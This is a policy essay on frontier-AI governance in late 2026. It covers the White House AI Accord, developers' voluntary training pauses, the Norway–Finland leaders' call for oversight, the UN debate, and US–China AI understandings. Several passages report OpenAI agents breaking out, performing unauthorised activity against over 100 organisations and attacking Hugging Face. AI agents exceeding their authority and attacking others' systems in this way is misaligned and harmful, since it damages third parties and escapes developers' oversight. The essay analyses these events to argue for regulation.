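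The Accord has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), contrasts the Accord with the president's June order, which set up a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. A company that broke its promise might be sued for deception, but the Accord provides no penalty.

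The Accord's signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops, so a law remains possible. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after its creation on 4 October, or around the start of February 2027. The companies' last deadline falls just before then, so the group could at least check who had met it.

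Suppose the developer with the three-month fault had signed the Accord. Its controls would probably detect the fault, its internal team would confirm it, and the auditor would report that the controls had worked. The board committee would then have to ensure that somebody fixed the fault, but it could let the company release the model first. Nobody at any of these four layers would have a duty to delay the launch. This may be why Zuckerberg, who saw no need for a joint slowdown, could praise the Accord as a significant step.

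### Restraint without a rule

People who trust the industry can make a reasonable case from these events. No law forced OpenAI to stop training in August or September, and it stopped far faster than a regulator could have made it. The European Commission, which had the strongest powers over frontier models, spent the same weeks waiting for answers to its questions. The September pause exposed real weaknesses. As soon as Amodei announced Anthropic's evaluators, Altman promised to match them. His promise is better evidence for a race to the top than the 2023 safety frameworks were, because it came before the Accord called for outside auditors. However, OpenAI has so far delivered less than he promised.

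The first argument for outside authority is that the companies paused after their agents had already broken out, and decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI waited three weeks to announce that it had resumed training. It has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, and the state's attorney general blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as ITPro reported. No court has yet ruled on his claim.

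Amodei himself now proposes federal legislation in his November essay (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and pace the frontier more generally. States could pass stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had obeyed the law. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead. But he also writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as "a complete solution" (quoted by Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

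Mowshowitz agrees with most of the proposal but doubts that it is strong enough to change what developers do. The major developers already test their models and hire outsiders to test them, so requiring this would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He also points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, which suggests that a company can give the regulator one document and follow a different one internally.

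The second reading fits the facts better, mainly because these pauses required so little sacrifice. Eleven days is about an eighth of the three-month repair. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since escaped agents can damage their developer's own systems and lead to lawsuits. The developer in the example would be more tempted to carry on, because the fault would endanger strangers, perhaps months later, while pausing would lose customers immediately. Only the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes close to that choice, and one decision, possibly made under government pressure, is weak evidence for a policy.

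The pauses do weaken the objection that a treaty-imposed halt would wreck the company subjected to it. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training twice in two months and released its flagship model in between. Its September routine would make a decent first draft of a treaty rule: stop the work, repair the fault, have someone attack the repair, and restart only if the attack fails. The drafters would mainly have to change who decides whether the attack has failed.

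## What governments would agree to in 2026: the leaders' call and the US–China guardrails

While developers were deciding for themselves when to pause, governments began two separate efforts to manage frontier AI. Norway and Finland gathered a group of mostly mid-sized countries to call for international oversight. The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, started discussing AI accidents with each other. Neither effort has produced a treaty, but they roughly show how much governments were willing to accept in the autumn of 2026.

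### The leaders' call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited other leaders partly by text message. Mark Carney of Canada replied within ten minutes that he would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the text of the leaders' call on 21 September.

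The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Canada, where Cohere is based, also signed. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), Britain did not sign, and neither did the United States, China or France, the home countries of OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

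The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
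3. UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The request to companies calls for a mandatory test, but companies cannot make a test mandatory for each other, and the governments do not promise to pass a law requiring one. The EU countries among them already have the AI Act, but most of the others would probably need new legislation.

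The proposed institution has a similar gap. Its only action would be to call a meeting of states when a model crosses a capability threshold, which the leaders left undefined. If a model turned out to help novices make viruses, the developer could release it before the states met. Governments could give the institution stronger powers later, but they have not yet agreed to create it.

The organisers deliberately avoided asking for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb wants the United States and China to join, and thinks some guardrails would serve both countries' interests. He would prefer a UN agency like the IAEA, but left the form open so that governments with doubts about the UN would not reject the whole idea. The decision not to ask for a pause seems sensible, since such a call would have attracted fewer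 signatures and ruled out an American one.

*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reported that Støre made the same comparison with the IAEA. The nuclear agency is an encouraging model, except that it took three and a half years to create, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to July 1957. That is about six times as long as the seven-month lead that Finke gives American AI developers over Chinese ones. The agency's inspections also covered relatively little until the nuclear treaty of 1970 gave it far more to inspect.

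### The argument at the United Nations

The day after the leaders published their call, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", The Irish Times reported. He also argued that rapid AI progress was no reason to restrain it with new global structures.

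The heads of two American developers took a different position at the same Security Council meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei's proposals included an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a system of evaluations to track AI progress around the world, according to Reporter.gr. The ban would be easy to sign, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method. The evaluations would add more, because the convention has no inspectors.

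China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was much friendlier to the UN than Kratsios was. He wanted countries to "form a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", with closer coordination of technical standards. In July 2025 China had also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host it in Shanghai. But China did not sign the leaders' call, and if "consensus-based" means that every state must agree, either China or the United States could block any inspection rule it dislikes.

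Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the most specific suggestion. He said the UN should consider treating AI as it had treated climate change and explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. He also thought the world might need an institution to set common technical standards.

The climate precedent is not very reassuring. Governments negotiated the UN's climate convention in about 15 months and adopted it in 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions, under the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005 and applied only to industrialised countries. China, which calls itself a developing country, had no limit to meet. The US Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

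An AI convention that gave China the same exemption would get the same reception in the Senate, and with better reason, because China is the main competitor. The United States did ratify the ozone treaty, which also gave developing countries extra time, but American companies had little to fear from Chinese competition in refrigerators.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and its proposed institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Critics wanted stricter rules. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said countries should immediately license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin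 civil rights group, warned that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking.

Spielkamp is right about the timing, but governments can enforce existing laws and negotiate at the same time. The laws he has in mind would mostly punish a developer after its agents had broken into something. The European Commission has also not finished its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

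### A telephone line between Washington and Beijing

Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the two AI commitments in the American fact sheet on the meeting. The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

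Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a good model for both. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. If radioactive material from an accident may harm another country, the government responsible must promptly report what happened, when and where.

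The attack on Hugging Face shows why a similar rule for AI would need to cover companies too. Suppose OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, with the channel already open. OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its agents were probably responsible, so Washington could not have warned Beijing before 20 July. By then the Chinese company might well have noticed the attack on its own.

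Even after 20 July, the warning could have been slow. If California's reporting law and its 15-day deadline applied to the incident, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell the state, which has no channel to Beijing. Victims of an accident at an American developer may know more about it than the US president does.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. A Chinese official who found hundreds of agents attacking a bank from American servers might reasonably suspect the US government, and an early call could stop China from retaliating. But a government responsible for a deliberate attack would also say that it was an accident. The caller would need to offer evidence, such as records of what the agents had done, and the developer would have to hand over those records quickly.

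Someone also has to answer the call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The AI channel may not exist yet. On 10 November, almost seven weeks after the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing it as a channel the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If this happens, it may be more useful than the telephone line, because the two countries could agree on what counts as a dangerous test result before arguing about how to respond.

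### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into its definition. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

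These understandings have very different standing:

| What the two sides would do | Who announced it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | The White House, September | Written fact sheet |
| Establish a channel for AI incidents | The White House, September | Written fact sheet |
| Exchange methods for testing models before release | Bessent, 10 November | Prepared speech, as an expectation |
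| Establish "minimum guardrails" | Press reports of the meeting, 19 November | No list of guardrails reported |
| Keep humans involved in major military actions | Bessent, 20 November | Television interview |

The military understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written agreements. A spoken agreement can still bind states in principle, but a government alleging a breach would first have to prove what the two presidents said to each other.

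According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up a broader action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", and Xi said the important thing was to carry out what the leaders had agreed. That plan would be an obvious place to write down the AI guardrails.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two versions of the military promise from Bessent. The broad version is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrow one is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck would violate the broad version but probably not the narrow one.

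The promise goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the White House did include that agreement in its written account of the meeting.

Checking the new promise would be very hard because inspectors, who can count chips in a building, cannot tell how much thought an officer gave to a decision. If a machine proposes 200 targets an hour and one officer approves them all, the officer has 18 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war unless clear rules reserved particular decisions for humans. He also said the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. That gives both sides a reason to shorten human review.

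None of this limits how either country trains or releases civilian models. The developer with the three-month fault could follow every understanding from Shenzhen without delaying its launch.

### Three days earlier

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. That same day the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. One of the nine, the United Arab Emirates, had also signed the leaders' call.

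China dislikes these alliances. In September, Fu criticised Pax Silica, an American effort to make supply chains for AI and semiconductors less dependent on China. The Irish Times reported that he complained of "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides and help a few major powers monopolise technology. China would also like to be one of those powers, but countries without frontier developers may still find his argument persuasive.

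Bessent saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support. When both teams know the gap between them, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Suppose chip restrictions widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity stays at 0.5. The leader's safety level then rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. But if the restrictions also raise enmity to 0.9, the safety level drops to 0.33 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. A bigger lead therefore improves safety only if the leader can get it without making its rival much more hostile, which Fu's speech suggests will be difficult.

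Enforcing the restrictions abroad could also help a treaty, because the American government has to find out who is renting large numbers of chips, and inspectors checking a compute threshold would need much the same records. However, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, but if they catch up, the United States will have less to offer China in exchange for restraint, and inspectors will have to count chips in Chinese factories as well as in Taiwan.

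### The case for keeping the lead

Trump's remark about opening up to each other contains the most serious objection to a treaty, that the country in front has the most to give up. This is a strong argument against a cap on model size. If American developers are seven months ahead and everyone has to stop at the same size, Chinese developers will reach that size seven months later and the lead will be gone.

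The argument is much weaker against a rule that makes each developer repair dangerous faults before going on. A three-month repair would cut the American lead from seven months to four, but the lead would return to seven once the Chinese rival reached the same point and made its own three-month repair. If the rival could copy the American repair and finish in one month, the lead would settle at five months. A government might accept that loss in exchange for a safer rival, particularly since its own country would also suffer if someone used a Chinese model to help start an epidemic.

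All this assumes that China enforces the rule on its own companies. The United States would be worse off with a treaty that only it obeyed than with no treaty. A country that sponsors a treaty can also be its worst violator, as the Soviet Union was with its biological weapons programme. American officials would be right to refuse a repair rule without inspections.

The United States would not have to give up its chip restrictions to get an agreement. If it kept them until inspectors had worked in China for some time, a Chinese developer that cheated would start from behind, with fewer chips. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both sides keep limiting their pace as long as each quickly notices when the other breaks away. China would want something in return for accepting inspections while still under restrictions, perhaps a fixed schedule for relaxing them.

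Bessent's argument that a lead is the best defence also leaves out accidents within the US. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American developer, and the US lead over China did not stop them.

Kratsios objects to who would make the rules. A body that began by testing models for biological dangers could later try to decide which political opinions a chatbot may express, and some of the governments voting on it would be censors. A slow body could also delay harmless products. These fears are reasonable, given how much control one version of MIRI's draft would give two governments over research in other countries.

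Drafters can limit the danger. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may ask only for information relevant to compliance and cannot punish companies, and countries can withdraw. An AI treaty could list the risks it covers and require a new ratification to add another. That would make it slower to adapt, a real drawback when models change every few months, but it would address most of Kratsios's objections.

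Other countries can also make his argument against the United States. In June an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and no foreign government had a vote in the decision.

The administration's position may be a little softer than its speeches suggest. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". Bessent joined the online meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call, according to Arab48, although the United States did not sign it. Some members of Congress want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

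### Rules made by two powers

Two governments can negotiate faster than 193, which is a good reason to start with the US and China. But according to The Irish Times, much of the rest of the world wants global rules so that neither a few companies nor a couple of major powers control the technology. Balakrishnan asked for collective action agreed "through an inclusive process".

Countries that feel excluded can also join the race. In the autumn Carney announced that Canada would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere. He told reporters, "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else," according to Global News. In the race model, each new competitor makes everyone less careful, so a two-power agreement that drove other countries to build their own frontier models could partly defeat its purpose.

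Reporter.gr observed that the countries behind the leaders' call mostly consume frontier AI rather than develop it, and that many analysts expect a global standards body to achieve little without American and Chinese support. But these countries can still refuse to buy frontier AI, and Aguirre wants countries to exclude any company that fails basic safety requirements.

The earlier example of a European ban suggests how much this could achieve. In that example, a developer made an extra €1 billion in three months by being careless, but stood to lose €1.2 billion if the EU, a fifth of its market, barred its model. Without a fine, carelessness is unprofitable only if the chance of being caught is above 83%. If the EU and the other signatories together provide 40% of the developer's revenue and all bar the model, the loss doubles and the required chance drops to 42%. That detection rate would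 still be hard to reach, but a group of well-funded institutes that shared test results might manage it.

The drawback is that the United States could retaliate by raising tariffs or withholding its best models from the countries that set the tests. A small country would struggle to withstand this alone, which is one reason for the signatories to write a common rule and promise to help any member that faces retaliation for applying it.

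Only six states signed the Paris Call in November: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain (Arab48). It cited the leaders' call as groundwork, but only five of the 20 countries that signed that call in September joined immediately. Leaders from Britain and Japan attended the meeting. Global News counted Japan among the endorsers, but Arab48 did not. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Two weeks later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence.

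The G20, a group of large economies, may be the best place to bring the two efforts together, since the United States and China both belong to it. Trump and Xi expect to meet at its summit in Miami in December. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will put AI at the top of the agenda. He has asked Britain's AI Security Institute to develop new international standards with the industry, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. Carney welcomed the plan on 1 December. Burnham could begin by signing the leaders' call, which Britain has still not done.

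### What a company would have to do

Neither effort would currently require anything of the developer whose model helps novices make viruses. Under the leaders' call, the developer should let independent evaluators look for the fault before release, but if they found it, the developer would have no duty to fix it before releasing the model. The US–China channel is for incidents, and a fault that has not yet hurt anyone may not count as one.

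On security, the leaders' call is better than the US–China understandings for civilian models, because testing before release makes it likely that someone will find a dangerous fault. But the call contains nothing about protecting models from theft. The US–China understandings deal with war and accidents, which the call hardly mentions and which give the two governments most to fear from each other. Neither government is likely to help the other guard its models, since each would like to have the other's.

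Governments seem most willing to make promises about transparency. The leaders want shared incident reports and evaluators with proper access, while the United States expects to exchange testing methods with China. These two systems would inform different people, so a warning sent through the US–China channel could be kept from a third country whose hospitals used the same model. The two powers could agree to pass such warnings on to other governments with the sensitive details removed.

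The leaders' call also does better on equity. It covers access to expertise and testing for every region, though it sets no budget or deadline, and any country's leader can still sign it. Only two governments have a say in the US–China dialogue. A developing country would be wise to support both for now, because it has more influence over the leaders' call but a failure of the US–China dialogue could harm it more.

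The easiest obligation to add would be a reporting rule for companies. Each government could require its developers to report a serious incident, or a test result that crosses an agreed danger level, within 24 hours, and promise to pass the warning to the other governments through the channel. This would add almost no work for a careful company. The developer could still release its faulty model, but the other governments would know about the fault in time to refuse the model.
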